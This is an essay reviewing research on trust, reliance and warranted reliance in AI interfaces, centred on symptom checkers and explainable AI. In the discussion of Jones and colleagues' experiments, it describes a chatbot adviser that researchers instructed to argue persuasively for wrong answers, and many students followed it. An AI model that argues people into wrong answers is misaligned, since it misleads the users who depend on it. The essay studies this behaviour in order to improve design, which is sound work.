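# Warranted reliance rather than trust as the design target for AI interfaces

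## Trust, reliance and the choice of a design target

Anyone who uses an AI system must decide how much to rely on its output, and the design of the interface influences that decision. Guidance for designers often treats trust as the goal. Human-factors specialists who studied autopilots and plant controls, and later researchers in human-computer interaction, have argued instead for warranted reliance, meaning that people should rely on a system as much as the evidence of its reliability supports, and no more.

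The two aims lead to different screens, as symptom checkers show. These are apps or websites that ask laypeople about their symptoms and advise them whether, where and how urgently to seek care. Suppose a woman opens one late in the evening with a chest pain that she takes for a pulled muscle. Both she and the app could misjudge how urgently she needs care. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* reports that laypeople are overcautious about whether they need care at all, yet miss a considerable proportion of emergencies, and make most of their errors when they feel certain. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that symptom checkers judged urgency correctly in 11.5% to 90.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople.

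A designer with the brief "make her trust it" might show her a photograph of a doctor, calm colours, a line about advanced AI and a single confident verdict. The brief has obvious commercial appeal. In a British survey, *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, people who trusted the tools' triage advice had more than twice the odds of using them, and people who found them reassuring had nearly four times the odds (though use may also increase trust). Medical researchers adopt the same goal. In TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, one of them says, after a trial of a diagnostic chatbot, that researchers need to learn which features of an interaction "can build patient trust".

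A designer asked to "help her rely on it when it is right" would build a different screen. It might show the app's record on chest pain separately from its record on rashes, and list the symptoms that should send her to hospital whatever the app advises. An honest record on chest pain would help her tell a good app from a bad one, whereas the doctor's photograph would encourage her to trust either.

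Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, came close to testing a screen designed to build trust. They asked 494 US residents without medical training to read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and judge whether he needed professional care. Each participant then saw the results screen of a mock app, which showed a doctor's photograph, an AI icon or a plain logo. The researchers had set the app to contradict the participant's answer. The pictures made no difference to trust, which averaged about 4.5 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. Yet 77.7% of participants switched to the app's answer, including 19 of the 34 who had said they were completely certain.

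Participants followed the app's advice at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. The man had athlete's foot, and an expert panel had judged self-care sufficient. When the app advised self-care, 79.7% of participants followed it, compared with 76.5% when it advised something else. The screen did little to help them tell good advice from bad. The stakes were low, since a visit to the doctor for athlete's foot does no harm, and each participant judged one written case about a stranger. Even so, Kopka and his co-authors concluded that raising trust further may not be a priority, and that designers should help users adjust their trust to what the app can do.

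It would be just as wrong to warn the woman against using such tools. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave 600 laypeople in Germany advice from either Ada, one of the better symptom checkers, or the chatbot ChatGPT. Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's did not change it. A user who had learned to distrust all such tools would miss Ada's improvement of about 11 percentage points. Some people are already cautious about chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 63 chatbot users about health advice and found that 48.4% had followed the chatbot's advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Whether their caution helped them depends on how good the advice was, which a survey of users' habits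 cannot show.

### Trust, reliance and vulnerability

Trust, as this literature mostly uses the term, is an attitude, the belief that a system will do what one expects of it, held by someone who accepts that its failure may harm her. Psychologists call this exposure to harm vulnerability, and without it the question of trust hardly arises. If the app tells the woman to stay at home and she is having a heart attack, she is the one harmed. Reliance is what she does, staying at home or calling an ambulance, whatever she feels about the app. Trustworthiness is the app's actual capability to do what she relies on it for. She cannot observe that capability directly and has to infer it from signs in the interface and its documentation. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call these signs trustworthiness cues, and criticize the AI field for focusing on making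 systems trustworthy and paying too little attention to how people judge whether they are.

The separation of attitude from behaviour comes from Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in automation*, which has shaped most later work. *Trust in automation* adopts a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may doubt the controller but hand over to it because he doubts himself more. The symptom-checker experiment of 2022 gives a small example of this gap between attitude and behaviour. People with a general inclination to trust technology reported more trust in the mock app but were not significantly more likely to follow its advice.

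Philosophers have often meant something narrower by trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes trusting people as relying on their good will, rather than on their dependable habits or their fear of being caught. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his routine and not on his concern for them. Broken trust, by contrast, feels like betrayal, or at least like being let down. Baier also wrote, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, but customers may have no choice except to keep buying there, relying on the security guards or on the shopkeeper's interest in his profits. As a first approximation, she defined trust as accepted vulnerability to another's possible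 but unexpected ill will. Read strictly, this definition means that the woman with the chest pain cannot trust her app, since software bears her neither good will nor ill, though she could trust the company or the doctors behind it. Under Lee and See's wider definition, she can trust the app if she expects it to help her in a situation where she could come to harm.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three problems in how people use automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned,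 and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley traced much of disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a danger is present in one case in a thousand, and an alarm detects 99% of real cases but also sounds in 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 cases, it will sound for 99 that are real and 999 that are not, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who learns to ignore it has good reason to, but will also ignore it when the danger is real. People may likewise learn to ignore a symptom checker that sends too many of them to hospital.

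Work on generative AI describes the two failures in terms of single outputs. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines over-reliance as accepting an incorrect output and under-reliance as ignoring a correct one. These ordinary definitions are enough for now, although researchers dispute what should count as appropriate reliance. According to the synthesis, over-reliance comes easily because these systems produce long, fluent text very fast, checking it takes effort, and users often treat the fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

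### Calibrated trust and what it left open

Lee and See argued that misuse and disuse both depend in part on a mismatch between trust and a system's capability, and they proposed three measures of the match. Calibration is the overall match between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If an app's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% and a user's confidence in it fell only from 80% to 75%, her trust would have poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

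A user can do well on one measure and badly on another. An app might be right about nine rashes in ten and six chest pains in ten. If a user consults it equally often about both and always expects it to be right three times in four, her trust matches its average performance exactly. But her trust is too low for rashes and too high for chest pain, where a mistake could kill her. Lee and See found evidence that people can make such distinctions. In laboratory studies of process control, a fault in one automatic controller lowered operators' trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones.

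The same review also found that trust often depends on features with no obvious link to capability. On websites, these include cool colours, a balanced layout, a street address and a formal photograph of an author. Poor reliability at the start lowers trust even after the system has improved, and distrust can reinforce itself because people who stop using a system no longer see it succeed. These findings led to Lee and See's best-known advice to designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

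Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea of appropriate trust to Muir's 1987 model for calibrating people's trust in decision aids, and describe a steep rise in research on it between 2012 and 2022. By then, researchers treated calibrated trust as a goal as well as something to measure. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, described it as the optimal state, in which trust exactly matches what the system can do and people neither misuse nor disuse it. Researchers shared the term but often meant different things by it. Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust, and noted that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance.

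Calibration also leaves many design decisions open. When people trust a system more than its capability justifies, a company can restore the match by warning them, improving the system or withdrawing the function that fails. Lee and See did suggest showing people information such as the system's past performance, intermediate results and intended purpose. But they allowed that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes serve people better than a more capable one they cannot understand, and they left that trade-off to further research.

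Calibration is also awkward to measure. A trust score of 4.5 out of 7 and an accuracy of 64% have no common unit, so researchers can't tell directly whether they match, only whether the score falls when the accuracy does. Trust can also match accuracy by luck. The doctor's photograph might raise a user's trust to the level a good app deserves, and her trust would stay there after an update made the app worse. The stricter notion of warranted trust rules this case out because it requires the system's trustworthiness to cause the trust. But even warranted trust is an attitude, and a well-calibrated attitude only makes the right action more likely. The woman comes to harm when she acts on bad advice or ignores good advice.

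For these reasons, it helps to define the aim in terms of behaviour and evidence. Reliance is warranted when its extent matches what the evidence of the system's reliability for the task supports, and changes as that evidence changes. This is a working definition, not an established one. It refers to evidence because nobody has access to a system's true reliability, so a person's reliance can be warranted even when the system gives a wrong answer. It specifies the task because a health app's record on rashes does not justify relying on it for chest pain. The definition leaves open how strong the evidence must be when an error could be fatal, and whether the user must hold the evidence herself or someone else may hold it for her.

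Those gaps leave room for four views of what to design for. The first is that trust should remain the target, provided the system's own performance causes it. The second is that trust is the wrong attitude to take towards a machine, so designers should aim only for reliance. The third is that designers should try to raise trust when people underuse a good system. The fourth is that the grounds for reliance should come mainly from audits, certification, law and liability, because what a user sees on the screen can rarely provide them.

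## Designing for trust that the system's performance causes

One approach keeps trust as the design target but restricts what may produce it. Users should trust a system because it does its job well, so that an improvement would raise their trust and a fault would lower it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into definitions and a test. The paper was written for researchers in explainable AI, who develop ways to show people how a model reaches its outputs. These researchers often gave trust as their reason for explaining a model but seldom defined it. Jacovi and colleagues kept the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, but other writers reject that choice.

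### Risk and contracts

Jacovi and colleagues base their definitions on trust between people. Like Lee and See, they define trust as an expectation about the other party combined with vulnerability to what it does, but they add that its purpose is to help people predict one another well enough to cooperate. They hold that a user who trusts an AI system is likewise trying to anticipate what it will do.

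Vulnerability requires risk, and a user faces a risk, in their sense, only if she regards some outcome as bad for her and as possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score meets this condition because a wrong score may lead him to lend to someone who defaults. The applicant meets it too because the score may keep her from getting a loan she deserves. But someone who already knows the answer to a question, and consults a system only because an experimenter told her to, has nothing at stake, so what she reports on a questionnaire afterwards is not trust.

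This condition rules out a good deal of research. Jacovi and colleagues applied it to ERASER, a collection of seven language datasets that researchers use to test explanations. For each task, they estimated whether a mistake could harm anyone and how much a person would depend on an AI system, judging by the length of the text she would have to read. Only two or three of the seven tasks were suitable for studying trust, including one in which the reader has to work out what a clinical trial found about a treatment. Experiments designed to study appropriate trust meet the condition more often. Among the 46 user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues examined, 78.3% included some element of risk, usually points or bonus pay that participants could lose. Only one study gave participants a task that was risky in itself, taking apart electric vehicle batteries.

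A user who accepts a risk must also have some idea of what she expects the system to do. Researchers often speak of trusting a model to be correct, but Jacovi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that this phrase is too vague. Two credit-scoring models are each right half the time. One guesses at random. The other makes systematic errors, and an explanation of its behaviour reveals which applicants it judges well. To add some numbers, suppose the second model is right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and a loan officer sees equally many of each. Its overall accuracy is still 50%, but an officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and disregard it for the rest. The explanation leaves the scores unchanged but helps him predict which ones will be correct. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness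 concerns this pattern, and whether the user can see it, more than the model's general performance.

They treat correctness as one example of a contract, which may be a legal document or only a shared expectation. They take the idea of a contract from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, who analysed trust as the belief that someone will keep a commitment. Miller, one of the four authors, gives an example of each kind of contract in a 2022 follow-up, *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* An air traffic control system may have a legal contract to calculate possible collisions correctly and within a time limit. A model that chooses which products to advertise may have only a social contract, under which people expect it to choose accurately and fairly but not to explain itself.

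Contracts can also cover properties other than accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues take examples from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, including protecting private data, resisting attack and avoiding unfair bias. Each contract applies in a particular context. A medical model, for example, may classify patients well if they resemble those in its training data but badly if they have unusual features. A user can therefore trust a system under one contract and distrust it under another. The psychologist Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and that it would crash on long ones with many images, so a single rating of his trust in the program would not have shown either belief.

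### The causal test

By these definitions, a system is trustworthy under a contract if it can keep that contract. A user's trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes that trust. If changing that ability would not change the user's trust, the trust is unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the test with a polished interface. A company with a large budget can afford both an attractive interface and a good model, so the two tend to occur together, even though the interface does not make the model accurate. A user who trusts the app because of how it looks would still trust it if the company switched to a much worse model, while a user who trusts it because its predictions have been good would trust it less once they got worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which a clinical interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without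 significantly improving the doctors' accuracy.

Inferring an app's quality from its appearance may be sensible, but that does not excuse a designer for encouraging it. If attractive apps usually work well, appearance is real evidence, and it seems harsh to call a user's trust unwarranted when she relies on it. People reasonably judge an unfamiliar restaurant by whether it is clean and busy, although neither makes the food good. But such a correlation lasts only while nobody exploits it. A designer who polishes a screen to raise trust improves the sign of quality without improving the quality, and as more companies do this, appearance stops being useful evidence.

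Jacovi and colleagues conclude from the test that trust is ethically desirable only if it is warranted. They concede that unwarranted trust may suit some parties, and that some organizations may ignore the distinction unless regulation forces them to observe it. They also see a use for warranted distrust. A user who distrusts a system believes that it will fail to keep a contract and refuses to depend on it, which differs from having no opinion. Warranted distrust lets people use an imperfect system safely, which matters because it may be prohibitively difficult to build one that keeps every relevant contract. For example, the designers of a symptom checker that is weak on chest pain should want patients to distrust it on that symptom.

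This changes what counts as success in research on explanations. According to Miller, most studies ask participants to rate their trust in a model after seeing an explanation and treat a higher rating as a good result. If the model is poor, a good explanation should lower the rating.

### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a system's capability can cause trust in two ways. They call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning. A patient may trust a doctor more when the doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, and a user may trust a model more when its way of reaching an output matches her idea of good reasoning. She needs to have that idea beforehand, and she needs to understand how the model actually works, not just have a plausible explanation of it. Even a simple idea of good reasoning would lead most people to doubt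 a model that judged the content of a text by counting its commas.

On specialist tasks, though, a layperson may have no such idea. A patient can easily follow a small decision tree (a chain of questions leading to a verdict) about chest pain, but she cannot tell whether it contains the right questions, so its simplicity gives her no grounds for intrinsic trust. Jacovi and colleagues make this point, yet they also describe explanation as uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust in general users. The two claims are consistent only for tasks that users already understand fairly well. People who consult a symptom checker because they do not know what their symptoms mean will need other grounds for trust.

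Extrinsic trust comes from results. A patient may trust a doctor because of the doctor's long record of correct diagnoses or degree from a medical school known for rigorous examinations. With AI, this amounts to trust in an evaluation, and it is warranted only if both the evaluation and the system are sound. Jacovi and colleagues define a sound evaluation strictly, as one that a system could pass only if it were capable of keeping the contract.

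They discuss three sources of such evidence. An expert can examine a system and vouch for it, but the user then has to judge the expert, who may have nothing to lose if the system fails. Records from actual use reflect real conditions, but nobody controls which cases come up, and the right answers may never be known. Test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers, can target a particular contract, such as equal accuracy for patients of different races, but they are imperfect guides to the cases a system will handle later. Any of these sources can mislead if conditions have changed since the evaluation or the score measures the wrong thing. Fairness, for example, has several formal measures that no system can satisfy all at once, so a good score on one does not establish that a system is fair in the sense the user means.

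### Changing the system and measuring again

Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether people's trust in a system is warranted. Researchers first measure how much people trust the system. They then change how trustworthy it is, perhaps by handicapping the model, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right. Finally, they measure trust again, and the size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

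In one earlier experiment, described by Mehrotra and colleagues, participants used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and then reported their trust. Miller required such variation in reliability in any study that claims to show that an explanation improves trust. He also required a task with a measurable outcome, a risk that participants know about and, where the aim is to observe trust in action, a real choice about whether to rely on the system. In one design he recommends, participants get to know a better and a worse system and then choose which will handle each new task, without seeing its answer first. In another, each participant knows only one system and chooses whether to use it or do the task herself. A third design keeps one system but varies the cases, so that participants see some it gets right and some it gets wrong.

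Miller goes further and argues that researchers who cannot alter a system's trustworthiness are not truly measuring trust. That is too strict for many real settings, since a hospital, for example, could not give patients a deliberately damaged symptom checker. Ordinary software updates that change a system's accuracy could be a rough substitute, but an update often changes the interface too, and then researchers could not tell which change affected trust.

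*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a close version of the procedure, run with a chatbot. In the first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for particular answers. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right for one group, right half the time for another and always wrong for a third. The students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

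The adviser's record affected whether students switched. Of the students whose adviser had always been right, 95% switched, compared with 80% when it had been right half the time and 61% when it had always been wrong. Only the difference between the highest and lowest rates was statistically significant. At the end, students rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation. The adviser that had always been right scored 4.1 out of 7, and the one that had always been wrong scored 2.5.

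In a second experiment, students did not receive the correct answers, and the effect disappeared. The three groups switched at rates of 90%, 88% and 89%. Because the researchers had run the two experiments at different times, they then randomly assigned 420 students to receive correct answers or not, and to either have a conversation or see only a one-line hint. The final question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and learned the correct answers, 67% gave in to the adviser with a perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among those who had conversations but did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

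These experiments differ from the procedure in some respects. Jones and colleagues compared different groups rather than measuring the same people before and after a change. They mainly recorded whether students adopted an answer, which measures reliance and not trust, and the students risked little beyond being wrong about a puzzle. Even so, the results show a difficulty in the procedure itself, because a change in a system can affect trust only if the user sees evidence of the change. The second experiment used three levels of adviser accuracy, from always right to always wrong, and students who never learned the right answers relied on the adviser equally at every level. They did rate the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the other two, but this did not affect their decisions.

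The same difficulty affects extrinsic trust. Suppose a patient trusts a symptom checker because she has read a rigorous evaluation of it. If researchers secretly damage the model and ask her again, her trust will be the same, because the evaluation she read has not changed. The procedure would class her trust as unwarranted, although it rests on good evidence. Her trust can still be warranted under the definition, which concerns what would happen if the system were different. If the app had been worse from the start, its evaluation results would have been worse too, and she would have trusted it less. To test this kind of trust, researchers would have to repeat the evaluation after altering the model and show users the new results. Designers can therefore make trust depend on performance largely by giving users evidence of performance, and new evidence when performance changes.

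### Trust that responds to performance but does not match it

Even trust that passes the causal test may be at the wrong level. Suppose a symptom checker is right 80% of the time and a user expects it to be right 95% of the time. After a bad update, it is right 60% of the time, and she lowers her expectation to 75%. Her trust fell by as much as the app's accuracy did, so it is still 15 percentage points too high. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which people have little trust in a nearly perfect system and only slightly more in a perfect one. Their trust moves in the right direction but is still much too low.

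Taken literally, the definition is looser still, because it requires only that trust would change if performance did, without specifying how much or in which direction. Hardly any user would go on trusting an app that began to give absurd advice, so at least a small part of almost anyone's trust would count as warranted. A more accurate symptom checker might contradict its users more often and lose their trust, and that trust would also meet the definition. Jacovi and colleagues surely did not intend this, and they do treat warrant as a matter of degree in their procedure. But researchers who report only that trust changed have shown very little.

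In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Part of that figure reflects the choice of a final question on which the student had felt unsure. The researchers estimated that about 40% of students would have switched by chance alone. The excess was statistically significant, which suggests that something other than the adviser's record, perhaps its arguments, was still persuading people. A designer who looked only at the gap between 95% and 61% would correctly conclude that trust was responding to performance, but would miss that most of the people with the worst possible adviser were still taking its advice.

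Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between appropriate, contractual and warranted trust. They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Contractual trust can be inappropriate, because a person can believe that a system will keep a contract that it cannot keep. Appropriate trust can also be unwarranted. In their example, a visitor trusts a shopping website because of its polished design, although she has no evidence about the quality of its products. If the shop happens to be as good as she believes, her trust is appropriate but unwarranted, because it comes from the design rather than the quality of the products. They expect warranted trust to be appropriate in most cases, which is plausible when users see plenty of evidence, but the students' behaviour shows that this is not guaranteed.

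Researchers do not always keep these properties apart. One paper in the review defines warranted trust as a match between a system's real capabilities and those that users perceive, without mentioning causes. Miller repeats the causal definition but also presents a table in which any trust in a trustworthy system counts as warranted. The visitor to the shopping website would have warranted trust according to that table, but not according to the causal definition. Readers therefore have to check whether researchers who claim to have produced warranted trust altered the system or only compared two scores.

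The review by Mehrotra and colleagues also includes a definition based on the level of trust, in which trust in a contract is appropriate if the probability the user assigns to the system keeping it equals the real probability. Both quantities are probabilities, so they have the common unit that questionnaire scores lack. The definition also combines well with the causal test. A designer could aim for a user who expects the app to be right about chest pain six times in ten because it is right six times in ten, and who would expect a different rate if the app's accuracy were different.

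Schmidt and Biessmann, whose work Miller describes, tried to measure the level of trust from behaviour. They calculated how much a participant's answers reveal about the system's answers, and divided this by how much they reveal about the correct ones. A ratio of one is supposed to mean perfectly calibrated trust, and a higher ratio too much trust. But on yes-or-no questions, the measure gives extreme distrust and extreme trust the same score, because a participant who always contradicts the system reveals its answers as fully as one who always agrees.

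### Unstated contracts and the people behind a system

All of these tests assume that someone has stated the contract. If a woman trusts a symptom checker "to help", researchers cannot tell which capability to alter or what would count as failure. She may expect it to recognize a heart attack, while its developers promise only general information. Jacovi and colleagues accept that contracts can be implicit, but insist that any discussion of trust make them explicit. They also urge developers to state which contracts their models fulfil so that users do not assume others. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds its theory on a stricter definition, which it credits to them, of trustworthiness as the capability to fulfil explicit commitments made in advance.

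Such commitments are easier to write for a credit score than for a chatbot. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar et al., 2025) points out that people use large language models far beyond the purposes their developers trained them for, so the usual idea of reliability no longer applies. A user who asks one chatbot about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a quarrel with her sister has at least three contracts in mind, and the company may have stated none of them. The causal test can still settle narrow questions, such as whether her trust in its legal answers depends on their accuracy, but not whether her trust in the chatbot as a whole is warranted.

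Defining trustworthiness as capability also leaves out motives. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known model of trust within organizations, in which a person is trustworthy if she is competent, wishes the other person well and follows acceptable principles. Jacovi and colleagues keep only competence, on the grounds that software has no intentions of its own. They accept that people may trust a system because of who made it. For instance, someone who has suffered discrimination may have more reason to trust a tool built by a team that represents people like her. But they class this as trust between people, which their definition of warrant does not cover, and leave it for later work.

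The omission matters because competent systems can serve other people's interests. The chatbot in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could have answered the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers because the researchers had told it to. The students who had learned the correct answers knew the chatbot was often wrong but could not tell why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. For a question about physics, a defender of the capability definition can reasonably say that the chatbot, as configured, was incapable of keeping a contract to give correct answers, and that the students were right to distrust it whatever the cause.

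The causal test works less well for a case that Paaßen and colleagues describe. A health insurer uses an AI system to estimate people's risk of various illnesses, and raises their premiums or refuses to cover them based on its scores. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every technical requirement. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it even if its scores are not too high, because the insurer would make more money if they were. If the contract is to estimate risk accurately, the system fulfils it, and the causal test makes her distrust unwarranted. A different contract could require the insurer not to use the scores against her, but no change to the model would make the insurer comply. Getting her to trust the scores in exact proportion to their accuracy would not address her reason for distrust either.

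Paaßen and colleagues add that people can trust and distrust the same system at once, such as by trusting it on the tasks for which it was built and distrusting it on others. Jacovi and colleagues can describe this as trust under one contract and distrust under another. Visser and colleagues raise a harder case, drawing on organizational research in which distrust is a separate attitude, marked by suspicion and vigilance, and not just the opposite of trust. On this view, a patient could have high hopes for her symptom checker's advice on chest pain and still watch it closely for mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues, who treat distrust roughly as trust in the negative outcome, have no obvious way to describe this combination. But Visser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and that work on the idea mostly repeats common-sense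 assumptions.

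## Designing for reliance and leaving trust out

A designer could avoid these complications by dropping trust as a target and asking only whether people rely on a system when they should. Some philosophers support this because they think a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. Some experimental researchers point out that trust questionnaires measure people's attitudes, while harm comes from what people do.

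### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued against a call by an expert group set up by the European Commission for trust in AI technology itself as well as in the people and organizations behind it. He compared three philosophical accounts of trust, all of which hold that a person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes it competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it does not. An AI system can meet those conditions. The rational account requires nothing more, because it treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. The affective account adds that the other party must act out of goodwill. The normative account adds that the other party must be obliged to act and deserve blame if it does not. Ryan holds that AI meets neither added condition, since it feels nothing about being counted on and cannot bear responsibility.

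He then argues that the rational account describes reliance rather than trust. His example, taken from the philosopher Potter, is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but they would hardly say they trust him. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, reaches the same conclusion about medical systems and would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

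Both philosophers worry about responsibility. If a patient dies after an AI system misdiagnoses her, Hatherley expects people to blame the designers, the clinician in charge or the hospital, not the software. Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy would help companies escape that blame, like a carmaker that denies responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. Ryan's fear is partly a prediction about how the word "trustworthy" affects courts and customers, and it would take evidence about both to support it.

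A better reason for designers to avoid trust is that it can be insensitive to evidence. Ryan, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, notes that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements of reliability, but that nobody expects them to place their trust in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes people who trust a friend despite evidence of his guilt. It also describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but secretly follows the car all the way, and so no longer seems to trust the driver. Trust that resists evidence and checking may be admirable between friends, but it would be dangerous in the user of a symptom checker, who ought to check the advice and change her mind when the evidence changes. A designer who created such trust would discourage the checking that safe use requires.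 The argument does not apply to trust in Lee and See's thinner sense, because a belief that a system will perform can change with the evidence.

Other philosophers set less demanding conditions for trust. Katherine Hawley, whose work on commitments Jacovi and colleagues drew on for their notion of a contract, denies that trust depends on goodwill. In her example, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and she eats the leftovers. She relies on him, but he has promised nothing. If they make a habit of eating together and discuss the next day's meal, he may have made a commitment, and she could reasonably feel betrayed if he came without food. A symptom checker cannot make a commitment, but its maker can, for instance by advertising that the app recognizes emergencies. On Hawley's account, as on Baier's, the woman with the chest pain could therefore trust the company but not the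 app. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer.

Some authors accept trust in the technology itself. Ryan discusses Mark Coeckelbergh, who writes of "quasi trust" in machines that seem to us something like other people, and Buechner and Tavani, who argue that people can trust a network containing both humans and artificial agents. Ryan replies that Coeckelbergh's quasi trust is misplaced trust. He answers Buechner and Tavani that an eBay customer trusts the company and its staff but only relies on the website. The philosopher Karen Jones thinks trust requires goodwill, but she wrote that agents "natural or artificial" could be trusted, which leaves room for trust in a machine with a will of its own.

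Paul Faulkner distinguishes two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do what is needed. If the other party fails, disappointment is justified but a sense of betrayal is not. Affective trust includes the expectation that the other party ought to be dependable, and only this kind can be betrayed. If Faulkner is right, much of the dispute over AI is about which of these should be called trust. Ryan and a defender of predictive trust could agree that people predict an app's performance and depend on it, and that the app does not care about them.

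### Whether users' beliefs about intent are an error

Jacovi and colleagues kept the word "trust" because people often treat AI as though it had intentions. They accept that people only rely on a stool to hold their weight, but they think "reliance" misdescribes how people relate to AI. For their purposes, they define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. By that definition, one woman might trust a symptom checker while her sister, who thinks of it as a calculator, only relies on it. Ryan could agree that the first woman trusts the app and add that she is mistaken.

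The designer may also have contributed to her belief. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people attribute different mental capacities to a language model depending on how it is described to them. A company that gives its chatbot a first name and a caring manner therefore cannot cite users' belief that the chatbot cares as an independent reason to design for trust.

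Designers should plan for such beliefs but avoid encouraging them. A user who thinks her symptom checker is concerned about her may assume that it would tell her if something seemed wrong. If the app asks about breathlessness only when she mentions it, she will take the lack of a question as reassurance. The designer can protect her, whatever she believes, by making the app ask about emergency symptoms every time. The designer can also leave out phrases such as "I'm worried about you", which support the false belief.

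Perceived goodwill may matter less to behaviour than the philosophical argument suggests. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a conversational AI's warmth and how far it tailored its answers to the user. Between 38% and 44% of participants changed a decision from approval to rejection after talking to the AI, with little difference between versions. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the AI's competence, which machines can earn, predicted reliance, and the link was weak.

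### When trust ratings and behaviour disagree

Much of the confusion about whether explanations increase trust may come from how researchers measure it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare two experiments on explainable AI. Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and found that explanations raised trust, which they defined as the share of cases in which participants followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and colleagues showed people how an algorithm made university admissions decisions and measured trust with a questionnaire. Their explanations improved understanding but did not change trust. The two results are compatible because Lai and Tan measured behaviour, while Cheng and colleagues measured an attitude.

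The same ambiguity appears in newer work. Jones and colleagues write that participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%, but these figures measure how often participants adopted the adviser's answer. A reader could easily mistake them for a finding about what participants felt.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people who express trust in a system will rely on it, while those who record only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people who rely on a system must trust it. The first assumption did not hold in a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Jones and colleagues saw a similar gap between trust and reliance among the students who never learned the correct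 answers.

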